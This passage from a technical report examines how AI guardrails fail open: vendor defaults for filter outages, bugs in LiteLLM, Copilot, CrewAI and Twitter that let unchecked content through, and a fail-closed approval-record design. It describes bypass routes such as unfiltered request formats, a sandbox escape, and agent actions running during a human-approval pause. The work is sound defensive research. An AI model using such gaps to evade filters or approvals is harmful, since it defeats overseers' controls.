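- a reply that reports an error, even if it also contains a valid score.

This test would catch several of the faults in the example function. But when it catches one, LiteLLM by default lets the request proceed and logs the status `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. LiteLLM's recommended sample configuration keeps this default. A customer who sets `fail_open` to false gets a 500 error instead, or an error event if the response has already begun streaming.

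LiteLLM doesn't explain why the two defaults differ. Three of its other integrations, XecGuard, PromptGuard and Vigil Guard, block by default when the filter is unreachable. LiteLLM's pages for all three describe this as failing closed.

The value "true" can have opposite effects in different filters' settings. `fail_on_error: true` and `block_on_error: true` block the request after a failure, while `fail_open: true` delivers it. An operator who switches filters and keeps the value "true" could reverse the policy.

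With the Model Armor integration, whether a request is blocked also depends on what counts as a failure. LiteLLM blocks a request by default if it contains a document that LiteLLM recognises but can't submit for scanning, for example because the file is over Model Armor's 4 MB limit or its encoding is corrupt. It also blocks attachments that consist only of a link or a file identifier, since it has no contents to send.

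Some customers routinely use such links, so LiteLLM has a separate setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, that lets the links through. It still blocks oversized documents, as well as requests when Model Armor itself fails. This setting is safer than setting `fail_on_error` to false, which would also let requests through during an outage.

LiteLLM lets images through unscanned even under the strict default, because it doesn't count an unsupported file type as an error. For results from external tools, the integration scans text but ignores images and audio. If the text is too large to scan fully, LiteLLM treats this as an error and withholds the result by default.

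### Separate settings for separate failures

A product can block content when its filter is unreachable but let it through when the filter replies without a usable verdict. Fiddler's filter, which customers can connect through LiteLLM, has one setting for each case. `unreachable_fallback` covers network and server errors, and blocks by default. `failure_mode` covers a check that times out or breaks inside Fiddler's service, and lets the content through by default.

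An operator might test this setup by disconnecting the filter. The gateway would block every request, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the system always fails closed. To test the other setting, the operator has to make a check fail while the filter stays reachable.

Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security product for AI agents, has the same division but fails open in both cases. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes three settings that all use the words "fail open" and "fail closed". The first applies when the DefenseClaw gateway sends a reply that is malformed or lacks a decision, and the second applies when the gateway is unreachable or returns a server error. The third overrides the first for a single command-line session. A customer who wants DefenseClaw to fail closed in both cases therefore has to change at least two settings, one in a configuration file and the other through an environment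 variable (a value that the operating system passes to a program).

Some filter libraries use the parser to handle unreadable verdicts. As the previous section described, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails typically treats an empty reply as unsafe. Mozilla's any-guardrail library instead makes the verdict easier to find. *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how an added instruction makes one filter, which reasons before it answers, end its reply with either `VIOLATION` or `SAFE`. Neither measure helps if the filter sends no reply at all, so the application still needs a policy for outages.

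### Libraries that continue by default

OpenAI's Guardrails library continues by default when a check can't run. According to OpenAI's February 2026 documentation, a developer has to set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an exception instead. The TypeScript version had the same default in October 2025, with the option named `raiseGuardrailErrors`. OpenAI gives no reason for the default beyond labeling it "Fail-Safe".

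Mend's library has a setting with the same name and default. In the May 2026 version, Mend explains that it doesn't treat an execution error as a safety violation. That is reasonable, but an error isn't an approval either. Applications can use the `execution_failed` field to record the verdict as unknown. The library also attaches the original exception, so a developer can find out what broke.

Because Mend also suppresses enforcement by default, a new installation blocks nothing, whether the filter finds a violation or fails. To block messages in both cases, a developer has to set `suppress_enforcement=False` and `raise_guardrail_errors=True`. If the developer changes only the first setting, the filter will visibly block test messages but let everything through when it breaks.

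### The documented defaults compared

In the table below, "delivers" means that the request continues without a verdict. The dates show when each version of the documentation was current.

| Product | Outage | Timeout | Unreadable verdict | How the caller can tell | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, Microsoft, April 2026 | Delivers | Delivers | Not stated | Error object in a successful response | No setting described |
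| Model Armor on Gemini, Google Cloud, October 2026 | Delivers | Not stated | Not stated | No signal described | No setting described |
| Unity AI Gateway, Databricks, May 2026 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Error that names the guardrail | Log mode |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM, November 2026 | Blocks | Not stated | Not stated | Error | `fail_on_error: false` |
| Gray Swan through LiteLLM, December 2026 | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers | No signal described, but LiteLLM logs it | `fail_open: false` |
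| Guardrails library, OpenAI, February 2026 | Delivers | Delivers | Not stated | Result shows no violation | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Guardrails library, Mend, May 2026 | Delivers | Delivers | Not stated | `execution_failed=True` | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Acteon, Penserai | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Reason attached to the denial | `fail_open = true` |

The two libraries' entries for outages and timeouts follow from their general rule for errors during a check. Only three of the eight products have a documented policy for unreadable verdicts. To learn how the other five handle them, a customer would have to send the application a malformed reply, or read the source code if the vendor publishes it.

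### When the strict setting has no effect

Log-only modes override a policy of failing closed. In Databricks' Log mode, the gateway records the evaluator's result without acting on it. If a guardrail fails or times out, the request passes silently. The only reminder is a small crossed-out shield icon in the list of guardrails.

Besides counting false alarms, customers can use this mode to estimate how often evaluator failures would block legitimate requests, because Databricks can store the status code and response time of every call to the evaluator. A team that looks only at the violations during the trial could miss these failures and discover them only when it starts enforcing the guardrail and legitimate requests are blocked.

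LiteLLM offers a similar `logging_only` mode for Model Armor, in which neither violations nor errors affect the response. Google Cloud customers can end up in such a mode without choosing it, because Google Cloud's command for turning on Model Armor across a project selects `INSPECT_ONLY` by default. They need a second command to make it block anything.

Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` in the configuration for Fiddler's filter but ignore it without reporting an error. An operator who reads the configuration file would mistakenly believe that the gateway fails closed.

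When a product lets responses through unchecked, people can find them later only if the product kept a record. If a customer has set LangWatch's gateway to fail open, the gateway logs a warning when it skips an output check, but it adds no dedicated field to the request's trace, the step-by-step record of how it handled the request. API7's gateway records more. Its release announcement, *AISIX 1.0.0*, points out that a successful response doesn't show whether a check finished, so the gateway records why it bypassed a check in a field called `guardrail_bypassed_reason`, includes bypasses in its metrics, and shows rules it could not load on a status page.

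## Which bugs have let unchecked content through?

A strict setting helps only if the service sends its content to the filter and acts on the verdict. Several deployed products have failed to do one or the other while the filter was working. Fewer of the known cases involve an outage, which the settings in the previous section address.

### Three faults in LiteLLM

The gateway LiteLLM lets an operator attach a safety filter to one model to check all of that model's responses. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) published a fix for a bug that had disabled this check for any response the gateway sent in one piece instead of streaming.

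For each request, the gateway keeps a list of filters and runs only those named on it. The code for streamed responses added the model's own filters to the list, but the code for complete responses did not.

Suppose an operator attaches a filter called `medical-advice` to one model. When the model streams a response, the list contains `medical-advice` and the filter runs, but the list is empty when the model returns a complete response. An empty list is also normal for a model with no filters, so the gateway raises no error and delivers the response. If the operator tested the filter in a chat window, where text usually streams, it would have worked. But a program that summarises documents overnight without streaming would have received every response unchecked.

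The fix, a pull request, added the missing step to the code for complete responses. A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers can review before it takes effect.

That change covered only responses. A later pull request, listed by the speed-testing service CodSpeed as *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook*, proposed adding the same step before the gateway checks a prompt. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.87.4* then list a change that makes a model's own filters check each prompt once, which suggests they had been checking it more than once. Each route through the gateway needed its own copy of the step, and developers had to find the gaps separately.

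Another LiteLLM bug mislabeled text sent to Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails. LiteLLM has to label each text as user input or model output because customers often set different rules for the two. In *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, the developer shivamrawat1 traced the bug to a function that always used the input label, even for the model's responses.

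A customer might let users type people's names into prompts but forbid the model to reveal names in its responses. If a response were labeled as input, Amazon's filter would check it against the prompt rules and find no violation, even if it contained names. The log would show that the filter had received the whole text and approved it, so the mistake would be visible only in the request's label. The pull request makes the function label responses as output.

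LiteLLM's input checks could also fail on its completions interface, which accepts an older request format that puts the user's text in a single `prompt` field. According to Red Hat's description of the flaw, *CVE-2026-12797*, an attacker could bypass the gateway's controls by manipulating that field. Administrators would believe that their blocklist and content checks were active when no input checks were running.

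Red Hat, which sells business software, describes this bug as a problem of confidence in the controls, not a way to run code or steal data. This distinction is standard in computer security, but it can make a filter bug look minor. A company that installed the gateway's filters to stop harmful prompts would lose the protection it installed them for.

### Checks that missed agents and mail folders

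Microsoft's customers have run into similar gaps. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, December 2025) describes a filter on Microsoft's AI platform that never triggered. Klymok created an AI agent that used GPT-4.1 and gave the model a filter set to block both prompts and responses at medium severity. The agent still replied normally each time Klymok tried to trigger one of the harm categories, and Klymok tried them all.

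A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied the same day that the filter worked when someone tested the model directly but not when an agent called the same model. Other customers had reported similar problems, and Microsoft's product team was looking for the cause. In the meantime, the moderator suggested moving to the newer version of the platform or sending the text to Microsoft's separate filter service.

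This is weaker evidence than a correction in the code, because the moderator inferred the cause from the symptoms and offered no fix. But if the diagnosis is right, the customer had done everything correctly. The settings page showed an active filter, and a direct test would have confirmed it worked.

A better-documented case involves the same kind of failure, but in data protection rather than harmful-content filtering. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, from processing it. In early 2026, Copilot's chat summarised such emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

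*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those two folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, so it had lasted at least 13 days by the time of the advisory. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says Microsoft has since deployed a fix and is monitoring the situation.

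The exposure was narrower than some headlines implied. Microsoft said the user had written the affected emails, according to a statement published by WFMD, an American radio station. But TechRadar points out that a sent email can include a whole conversation, with other people's messages. The policy was also meant to keep labelled text away from the assistant, whoever was asking.

An administrator could easily have missed this bug in a test. A labelled email in the inbox would have stayed out of Copilot's summaries, and few people would think to repeat the test in each folder.

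### "The contents are not filtered"

In January 2024, GPT-4 returned an empty response to a developer's script that had worked the day before. The script used the model to choose and call functions in other software. The developer posted the output on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, and it included an error with the message "The contents are not filtered".

The output's finish reason was `stop`, which normally means the model completed its response. The usage figures counted 1,192 generated tokens, but the content field was empty, as were the filter results for the prompt. Other developers had the same problem, one of them for four days, and they suspected Microsoft's Azure service and a particular generation of models. Some got a response by switching to an older model or by removing the function definitions from the request.

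Azure's filter was supposed to check the response and attach its results, and Azure documents this error object as meaning that it did not. The thread does not establish why the filter failed or why the text disappeared, and the two problems may have had different causes. Because the response had no text, the thread also contains no example of harmful text getting through.

The error was in the field `content_filter_result`, not the similarly named field that Microsoft later documented. The forum post about a blocked Cantonese term, from a year later, shows the error in the same field, so clients could have missed it for at least that long. In the later case, Azure did deliver the text.

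The developer found the filter error by accident while trying to fix a script that the missing text had broken. If the function call had arrived intact, the script would have kept running, and the developer would have had little reason to print the full response.

### Known abuse images on Twitter

Large social networks check uploads much as AI services check responses, and one of the clearest public cases of a failed check comes from Twitter. Many platforms use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a numerical fingerprint of each image and compares it with those of known child sexual abuse images. A matching upload should never appear. This is much easier than judging new content, because investigators have already identified the images.

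In *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM*, Thiel, DiResta and Stamos (2023) investigated Instagram and Twitter accounts that advertised such material. They worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. To avoid storing illegal images, their software ran each image from Twitter through PhotoDNA and then discarded it. They did not set out to test Twitter's filter, and they expected no matches because Twitter should already have removed any image that PhotoDNA could recognise.

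The software found more than 40 matches in about 100,000 tweets dated between 12 March and 20 May 2023, according to Techdirt's *Research Shows Twitter Was Missing Known Child Sex Abuse Material* (2023). That is about one in 2,500, but this rate is a poor estimate for Twitter as a whole because the investigation concentrated on accounts and hashtags connected with the trade in this material. The dates don't show when the fault began.

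The researchers no longer knew anyone on Twitter's safety team, which had lost most of its staff, so they had to find an intermediary to arrange a briefing. The problem appeared to be over by 20 May. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls it "an apparent regression", meaning that a check that used to work had stopped working.

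Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in a podcast transcribed in Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media* that he thought a service had broken and "there's a dashboard that nobody was looking at with a red light". He was inferring this from outside Twitter. If he was right, Twitter's software detected its own failure but kept publishing images, and the alarm had no effect because nobody saw it.

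The researchers also could not confirm that the repair lasted. Twitter later cut off their access to its data, which ended the only independent check that had caught the fault.

The same investigation found a different problem on Instagram. When someone searched for certain hashtags, Instagram warned that the results might be harmful and offered a button to view them anyway. Instagram had designed this warning for subjects such as eating disorders, where a warning may be more suitable than a ban, but it also showed the warning for hashtags used to trade illegal images, apparently for many months.

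In this case the check recognised the search as dangerous, but the code that acted on the verdict offered the results anyway. The posts were mostly advertisements that did not show illegal images, so the button led users to sellers and not directly to the material. After the report came out, Instagram's owner, Meta, also found that some of the software that sorted users' reports of child abuse was broken. The Stanford group says platforms have since updated their safety measures.

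### A fallback that weakened a sandbox

The AI agent framework CrewAI had an unusually well-documented bug in which a failed check led to a less safe mode, though it affected code isolation rather than content filtering. CrewAI's agents could write Python programs and run them with a component called the Code Interpreter Tool. The tool was supposed to run each program inside Docker, software that uses containers to isolate programs from the rest of the machine.

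If Docker was unavailable, CrewAI's tool ran the program in a weaker environment called SandboxPython. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-2287. CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University group that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool did check at the start of every execution, and that its documentation described the fallback. In both accounts, the program still ran when Docker was unavailable.

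CrewAI did accept that the switch was silent and that users might expect Docker's isolation to apply throughout. The weaker environment blocked a list of dangerous Python modules, but the list omitted one that let a program break out. If Docker was down, an attacker who could influence the agent's instructions could therefore gain control of the machine. The list permitted every module it didn't name, which is a small-scale version of the mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

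Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported the flaws, and CERT notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026. When CERT published its note on 30 March, no complete patch existed, and CrewAI was still considering clearer warnings and an option to fail closed. By 20 May, CrewAI had removed the whole tool, including the fallback. It now directs developers to other products that run code in isolation.

### The faults that recur

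The most common fault in these cases is that the check does not cover every route the content can take. LiteLLM's filters covered streamed responses but not complete ones, and its input checks could miss requests in the completions format. Copilot's policy covered the inbox but not two other folders. The Azure agent probably had the same fault. These gaps all violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Blocking content after a filter error would not close them, because a filter that never receives the content cannot report an error.

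The most obvious test can also miss these gaps. An operator checking whether a filter works will usually send it something forbidden by the easiest route, such as a chat window or a "try it out" page, and in several of these products the filter worked on that route. The gaps probably appear because developers add new response formats, interfaces or kinds of agent, and someone has to remember to include the check each time.

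Two of the cases involve an ineffective verdict. Amazon's filter judged responses by the rules for prompts, and Instagram warned users about illegal material but invited them to continue. More reliable filters would not have helped in either case.

Fewer of the bugs in this group treat an error as approval. The Azure responses and CrewAI's fallback are clear examples, and Twitter may be another. Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling at about a quarter of the language-model calls they examined, and several large platforms document it as their policy, so such failures are probably common but seldom become public. An outage may end within minutes without a repair, whereas a missing line of code stays in place until someone finds it.

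### Why bug reports cannot show how common these failures are

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, partly because of how people discovered them. A developer noticed the Azure error because some text was missing, and researchers found the images on Twitter because they were running the same scanner for another purpose. Users also can't be relied on to report failures, since someone who wanted a harmful response won't complain about receiving it.

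Public records also over-represent products whose developers work in the open. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) collects five more reports of filter failures in LiteLLM, one of which covers nine separate faults. The list is second-hand, so it can't establish that each fault was real, but it shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of bugs. LiteLLM has a long list of known bugs at least partly because anyone can read its code and file a report, while a company with private code could have just as many bugs without publishing any.

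Even when a company admits a failure, it may not explain the cause. In February 2025, Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, showed users graphic footage of violence and death. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that Meta apologised the day after users complained and said it had fixed an error, but gave no details. Some of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so part of Meta's system had apparently flagged them. SiliconANGLE's *Meta issues apology after Instagram started flooding people’s feeds with obscene content* (2025) reports that users saw them even with the setting meant to limit such material turned on. The recommendation software may have ignored the label, but a ranking error or a faulty update would also fit these facts.

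The line between a bug and a policy is also unclear. One report on Theory Delta's list says LiteLLM skips output checks on "pass-through" addresses, where the gateway forwards a request to another service. But LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* states that all filters are off at these addresses unless the customer enables them. The report may still describe a real bug, since it says the input checks did run. A survey that counted only bugs would leave out customers whose content goes through unchecked because they never read about the default.

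A bug report usually describes the faulty code, not its effects. Estimating the harm from LiteLLM's skipped check would require knowing how many operators attached filters to individual models, how many complete responses those models returned while the bug existed, and how many of those responses the filter would have blocked. Operators could get the first two numbers from their own records. They could get the third only if they had kept the responses and could run the skipped check on them.

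## How can code make approval impossible after an error?

A service can stop errors from turning into approvals by delivering content only when it has evidence that a completed check approved exactly that content. A crash or timeout leaves no such evidence, so the release gate withholds the content.

### The property to guarantee

The evidence is an approval record, a small data object that the filter's code creates when a check ends in approval. The release gate may deliver content *c* at time *t* only if it has an approval record *r* that meets four conditions:

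- verdict(*r*) = approve
- hash(*r*) = *H*(*c*)
- policy(*r*) = the current policy version
- 0 ≤ *t* − time(*r*) ≤ *L*, where *L* is a limit such as 30 seconds.

*H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of any data. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same fingerprint, so an approval record for one response can't release another. The policy version rules out approvals made under earlier rules, and the age limit keeps old records from accumulating as usable permissions.

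The content *c* must include everything the verdict depends on. "Yes, that amount is fine" is harmless in reply to a question about salt, but not in reply to one about sleeping pills. So *c* should contain the response, any attachments, the conversation, and an identifier for the request.

This property restricts which responses are delivered but doesn't guarantee that any are, so a gate that withheld everything would satisfy it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) treats these two goals separately for a gate that authorises robot actions. It proves that the gate accepts only actions within a mission the operator has signed, and also that it accepts every action that meets all the conditions.

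### Machines that stop when a signal disappears

Industrial engineers call the same principle "de-energise to trip". On a factory press, closing the safety guard can complete an electric circuit. The current holds a relay closed against a spring, and the closed relay supplies power to the motor. If someone opens the guard, the current stops, the spring opens the relay and the press loses power. A cut wire, a loose connector or a blown fuse has the same effect, and the designer didn't have to list these faults in advance.

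In the opposite design, "energise to trip", a signal stops the machine. If a wire is cut, the machine keeps running and its stop button doesn't work, which nobody may notice until they need the button. A chat service works this way if it delivers every response unless its filter blocks it.

An approval record is data, so it can outlast the filter that created it, whereas a current stops as soon as its source fails. The record therefore needs an age limit. Relays can also fail dangerously, because their contacts can weld together or a short circuit can keep feeding the coil after the guard opens. Engineers therefore often install two relays and monitor both.

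### Three results instead of two

If a safety check can return only true or false, the programmer has to record an unfinished check as one or the other. The function should instead return approve, block or unknown, and only an approve result should contain an approval record.

The filter in Zeph, an AI agent written in Rust, comes close to making approval impossible after an error. It returns `Safe`, `Flagged` or `Error`, and timeouts and failed requests become `Error`. But the result's `should_block()` method returns false for an error. This is deliberate, since one of Zeph's tests checks for it and a comment tells programmers to call a different method to find out whether an error should block. A programmer who calls only `should_block()`, the method with the obvious name, will let content through when the filter fails. A separate `Error` result helps only if the easiest way to check the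 result also blocks on errors.

Zeph also classifies unreadable replies as `Flagged` instead of `Error`. If the filter is set to block, it withholds the content but counts the unreadable reply as a detected attack. If the filter is set to warn, the content passes, like other flagged content.

Zeph's `Safe` result contains no evidence that a check took place. Any code that imports the public type can create `GuardrailVerdict::Safe`, and the filter itself returns it for blank text without calling its model. The filter can also return `Safe` after checking only the beginning of a long text.

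### One line that creates approvals

The earlier faulty function started from "no violations" and kept that result through every failure. In the version below, `check` starts with no result, and only one line can create an approval record.

```
 1  function check(content):
 2      try:
 3          snapshot = freeze(content)
 4          reply = ask_filter(snapshot, time_limit=2)
 5          result = strict_parse(reply, expected_hash=hash(snapshot))
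 6          if result.verdict == "block":
 7              return Block(result.categories)
 8          if result.verdict == "approve":
 9              return Approve(ApprovalRecord("approve", hash(snapshot),
                                   result.policy_version, now()))
10      except AnyError as error:
11          log(error)
12      return Unknown
```

Line 3 makes a copy that no other code can change, so the filter checks the same text that line 9 records. Line 5 raises an error unless the reply is complete, has exactly the expected fields and contains one of two exact verdicts. Zeph's parser is stricter than a search for the word "safe", but it accepts any reply that begins with "SAFE" and a space, so "SAFE is not how I would describe this" would count as an approval. Weng and colleagues recommend that parsers raise an error on failure and never fall back to free text.

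Alexis King popularised the underlying idea in the essay *Parse, don't validate* (2019). Validation checks the input but leaves it in its original form, so later code can't tell whether it was checked. Parsing converts the input into a new type that only valid input can produce. Here, the input is the filter's unstructured text reply, and the new type is an approval record, which only a readable approval can produce.

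Line 5 also compares hashes. The filter service computes the hash of the content it received and returns it with the verdict. If code cuts the content to 2,000 characters before it reaches the service, as the faulty function does, the hashes differ and the verdict is unknown. The same test catches a reply that belongs to another request. It can't detect a filter model that ignores the end of a long text that the service received in full, so the service has to return an error for anything longer than its model can process.

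The policy version comes from the filter's reply for a similar reason. Suppose the filter begins a check under version 7 and an operator installs version 8 before the check finishes. If line 9 looked up the current version, it would label an approval under the old rules as version 8. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system for authorising coding agents' actions that avoids this error. The system's signed receipts copy the policy's fingerprint from the entry made at the time of the decision and never recompute it from the current policy file.

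### A gate that accepts only the record

The release gate is a separate function, and only this function has access to the user's connection.

```
13  function release(content, record):
14      copy = freeze(content)
15      if (is_genuine(record)
16              and record.verdict == "approve"
17              and record.hash == hash(copy)
18              and record.policy_version == current_policy_version()
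19              and 0 <= now() - record.time <= 30):
20          user_connection.send(copy.response)

21  function answer(request):
22      content = model.write(request)
23      verdict = check(content)
24      if verdict is Approve:
25          release(content, verdict.record)
26      else if verdict is Block:
27          show_notice(REFUSED)
28      else:
29          show_notice(CHECK_FAILED)
```

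Lines 16 to 19 are the four conditions of the property. `is_genuine` confirms that line 9 created the record, using a method that depends on the programming language. The gate makes and sends its own copy of the text, so no other code can swap the text between the comparison and the delivery. If someone later adds a step that inserts a link into the response after the check, the hash will no longer match and the gate will withhold the response. Users will complain, and the programmer will have to move the step before the check.

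Users still need a message when the service withholds a response, and that message has no approval record. `show_notice` therefore accepts only the name of a prewritten notice. If it accepted any text, a programmer could pass it an error message that quotes the response, even indirectly. For example, Zeph copies an unrecognised filter reply into the stated reason for flagging a text, and a filter that is a language model may quote the text it was checking in its reply.

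### What each failure leaves behind

Two steps prove that an error can't lead to approval. Line 20 is the only instruction that delivers a response, and it runs only if all the conditions in lines 15 to 19 are true, so every delivery needs a genuine record. Line 9 is the only instruction that creates such a record, and it runs only if the filter replied in time with a complete and readable approval. If anything fails before line 9, the gate has no record to accept.

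| Failure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Line 4 raises an error after two seconds | Unknown, no record |
| Exception, such as expired credentials | The line that fails raises an error, and line 10 catches it | Unknown, no record |
| Malformed answer, such as `{"error": "too many requests"}` | Line 5 raises an error because the reply has no verdict | Unknown, no record |
| Empty answer | Line 5 raises an error because blank text is not a complete reply | Unknown, no record |
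| Crash of the filter | Line 4 loses the connection or times out | Unknown, no record |
| Crash of the program that runs `check` | No further line runs | No result, no record |

The error handling can fail too. If the disk is full, line 11 may raise another error, and `check` then returns nothing. A careless caller might catch that error and call `release` with an empty value instead of the record, but the condition in line 15 would be false. If the gate can't read the current policy version, line 18 raises an error before line 20 runs. A crash after line 9 leaves a genuine approval for a response that the user hasn't received, which is inconvenient but safe.

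A single mistake in `check` is also less dangerous now. The faulty function's last line returned "allowed", and the calling code acted on that word. If a programmer mistakenly changed line 12 to return an `Approve` without a record, the gate would still withhold the response.

Chepuri and Srivastava's gate is structured similarly. It checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity and several other conditions, can reject at any of them, and accepts only on the last line. An independent safety check must then also accept before the robot's controller moves anything.

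### Removing every other route to the user

The proof assumes that a response can reach the user only through line 20, but chat services tend to have many other routes. The server may save a response to the conversation history before the check, in which case a withheld response appears when the user reloads the page. A phone notification may show the first sentence, and a second model may write a title for the sidebar. An agent with an email tool can send the user the whole text.

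A programmer could add a check to each of these, but it is safer to make them unable to deliver anything. Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of protection: an instruction in the model's prompt, a check in code, and the absence of the ability. The model can ignore an instruction and a check can have a bug, but a component without access to the user's connection can't send text over it. In the 40 agents they examined, only 25% of the constraints that needed the strongest protection had it. Developers relied on a check in code for another 40% and on a prompt for 8%.

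*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found a related gap in software frameworks for building agents. Many of these frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action. Khan wrote small test programs that ran an approval step and another action in parallel branches, and recorded whether the other action ran during the pause. It did in all five frameworks that can pause before an action. The pause stopped only the branch with the approval step, so an email in the other branch could go out while the person was still deciding.

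Khan then tested real models in unmodified frameworks, and the leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened every time a model planned the two steps in parallel. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which didn't expose the gap, so a team could test such an agent for weeks without noticing it.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every outside effect must go through. It holds each effect until someone approves or rejects it, and cancels it if it is rejected. SoundGate stopped the leaks on all the frameworks, adding about a millisecond per write. The guarantee holds only if no effect bypasses the program, and for network traffic Khan enforces this in the operating system's kernel instead of relying on the agent's code. A chat service can do the same by blocking the application's outgoing network traffic except to the filter,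 the model and the release gate.

### Holding back a streamed response

In a streamed response, the release gate has to hold each segment until the filter approves it. The simplest safe method is for the filter to check all the text so far whenever a new segment is ready. When the model has written 200 tokens, the filter checks them, and the gate sends them if it receives an approval record. At 400 tokens, the filter checks all 400. The gate tracks what it has already sent, confirms that the new record covers that text plus the new segment, and sends only the new segment.

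Rechecking the whole response so far after each segment takes more computation than a single check at the end. For a response of 2,000 tokens in ten equal segments, the filter processes 200 + 400 + … + 2,000 = 11,000 tokens. NVIDIA's library reduces this by checking overlapping chunks. In an example from NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400 and releases 201 to 400. With those settings, the filter processes 2,450 tokens for the same response. But it never processes tokens 1 to 150 together with anything after token 200, so it can miss instructions that are harmful only in combination.

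Holding segments also delays the text. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes four seconds to fill a 200-token segment, and the user sees none of it until the check is done. Amazon's filter still holds segments by default. Its asynchronous mode can't mask personal details.

By default, NVIDIA's streaming function raises an error if a developer has set up output checks but hasn't enabled them for streaming. Without this error, a program that switched from complete to streamed responses could silently lose its output checks. LiteLLM had a similar problem in reverse.

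Even with full context, each approval covers only the text so far. The code can therefore guarantee that every segment of a stream was approved before it was sent, but no approval record covers the whole response until the last segment. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming filter as one that judges each token using the user's prompt and the preceding tokens, and reports that such filters often refuse sensitive but harmless content and are less effective against jailbreaks.

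If the third check times out, the gate stops releasing text, but the user still has the first two segments. Those may read "You can take both medicines together" without the warning about kidney disease that was coming next. Where a partial answer could be dangerous, a service can hold the whole response until it passes the final check.

### What a compiler can enforce

The proof depends on `is_genuine`, and in Rust the compiler can do its job before the program runs. A programmer puts the record's type and the `check` function in one module and makes the record's fields private. Code outside the module can receive a record and pass it on but can't build one. Code Maven reproduces Rust's explanation of the resulting error, E0451, with a type that has one public and one private field. A line outside the module that tries to set both fields doesn't compile. Rust's test suite also checks that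 the compiler rejects a similar attempt.

If `release` accepts only an `ApprovalRecord`, a programmer can't pass it the word "allowed", an empty value or an error. Rust has no general "nothing" value that fits every type, so the careless caller described above would get a compile error. The compiler also rejects code that sorts a verdict by case but leaves out a case, such as *unknown*.

Rust can also limit a record to one use. By default, passing a value to a function transfers ownership of it, and the compiler rejects any later attempt by the caller to use it. A caller that passes a record to `release` therefore can't use it again to release a second copy of the response. Programmers lose this protection if they allow the record's type to be copied.

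A compiler checks only what the types express. Code anywhere inside the filter module can still create a record, so the module should be short enough for a reviewer to read in full. Rust also lets programmers bypass some rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, although a team can forbid these. Automatic conversion from JSON is a subtler risk, because one line added above the type can generate code inside the module that turns any JSON text with the right fields into a record.

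Private fields don't stop code from opening its own network connection to the user, but some newer type systems address this. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote their actions as programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which code may use which abilities. The compiler reliably prevented information leaks and harmful side effects, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. A chat service could treat the user's connection as one of these abilities and give it only to the gate.

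### Why Python needs a separate process

Most AI services contain a lot of Python, and Python doesn't protect an approval record in this way. A leading underscore marks a field as private only by convention, and any code in the program can create an object of any type or replace a function while the program runs. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) point out in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* that such code can also replace the guardrail itself. They therefore put the check in a separate process and treat it as a denial if that process can't be reached or its answer can't be read or verified.

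For a chat service, the separation needs three programs. The filter service has a secret signing key. The application has the model's response but neither the key nor the connection to the user. The gate has that connection and can verify signatures. The application sends the response to the filter, receives a signed record, and passes the response and the record to the gate. If a bug in the application loses the record or sends the wrong one, the gate withholds the response.

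*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a receipt that lets an AI agent's software detect when the model invents the result of a tool call. The program that runs the tool writes the receipt, which contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. It then computes an HMAC, a code that depends on the data and a secret key. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

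If a filter signs its approvals with an HMAC, the gate that checks them could also forge them, because creating and verifying an HMAC require the same key. With a public-key signature such as Ed25519, the filter signs with a private key and the gate needs only the public one. The signature also has to cover every field the gate relies on. In the tool receipt, the HMAC doesn't cover the count of results, which does little harm because a program can recount them from the output, but a gate couldn't trust a verdict that the signature didn't cover.

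The gate must check more than whether a signature is valid. Zhou used his own key to sign receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example by naming a different decision. The existing verifier accepted five kinds of contradiction because it confirmed the signature without comparing the copied fields with the log entries. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 test cases gave the expected results. Leaving out line 17 of the gate above would similarly let a signed approval for one response release another.

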